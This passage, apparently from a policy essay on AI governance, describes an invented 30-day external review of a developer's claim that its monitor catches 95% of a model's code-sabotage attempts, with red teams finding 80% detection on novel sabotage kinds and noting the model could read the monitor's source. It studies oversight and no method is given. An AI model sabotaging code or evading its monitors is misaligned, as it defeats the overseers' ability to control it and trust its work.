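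In this invented example, a developer wants to let its staff use a new model for ordinary programming. Claim 4 in its safety argument is that its monitoring system will catch at least 95% of the model's attempts to sabotage code. A standing team and a team from the pool, each with four people, examine the argument.

| Day | What happens | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer hands over its numbered claims, the evidence and access to the model | Both teams |
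| 2–14 | The teams work separately and list every request the developer refuses | The board's safety committee |
| 15 | Each team submits its first findings | The developer's engineers and the committee, at the same time |
| 16–20 | Engineers point out factual mistakes, and the teams read each other's work | Both teams; the committee keeps the first versions |
| 21 | The pool team files a signed objection to claim 4 | The chief executive, the committee and a government testing body |
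| 26 | The chief executive answers in writing | Both teams, the committee and the government body |
| 28 | The pool team replies, and the standing team adds its own view | The chief executive, the committee and the government body |
| 30 | The committee votes on whether the model can go ahead | Both teams and the government body |

The standing team plants 200 acts of sabotage, all of kinds it has used before, and the monitor catches 194 (97%). The pool team invents new kinds, and the monitor catches only 48 of 60 (80%). Even allowing for chance in a sample of 60, the true rate for the new kinds is probably between 68% and 88%, well below the 95% that the developer claimed.

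The two teams disagree about whether claim 4 is good enough, and only the standing team thinks it is. Both have measured correctly, but they disagree about which kinds of sabotage the model would attempt. They agree on a written summary of the disagreement before anyone responds to it, as in the nuclear regulator's procedure.

The chief executive can have the monitor repaired and let the pool team test it again, let staff use the model only for tasks in which a person checks the code, or reject the objection and explain why. Suppose the chief executive rejects it because the new kinds of sabotage would require the model to know how the monitor works, and the pool team replies that the model will be able to read the monitor's source code. A committee member with no technical training could see that this is a serious problem.

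If the committee still votes to proceed, staff can start using the model, because the pool team has no veto. Within a week, the company publishes the objection, the answer, the reply, both teams' results and the names of those who voted in favour. It can withhold details of the sabotage methods until it has repaired the monitor, but it must mark what it removed, and the pool team can say how much the missing material matters. The committee must name in advance what would reverse its decision, such as one confirmed act of sabotage that the monitor missed. The pool team repeats its test after 60 days.

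If the chief executive doesn't answer by day 26, the model stays in the research environment for up to 14 more days. After that, only the committee can allow the model to leave, and the committee must state publicly that nobody answered. If the developer drops claim 4 and relies on a different safeguard, both teams get another week to examine the new argument.

Regardless of what the reviewers wrote, the pool team's members stay eligible for the next draw and the standing team's contract still runs for its full term. At the $500,000 per person-year assumed earlier, the eight reviewers cost about $330,000 for the month. The review needn't delay the model by the full 30 days, since the developer can start it while its own staff are still testing.
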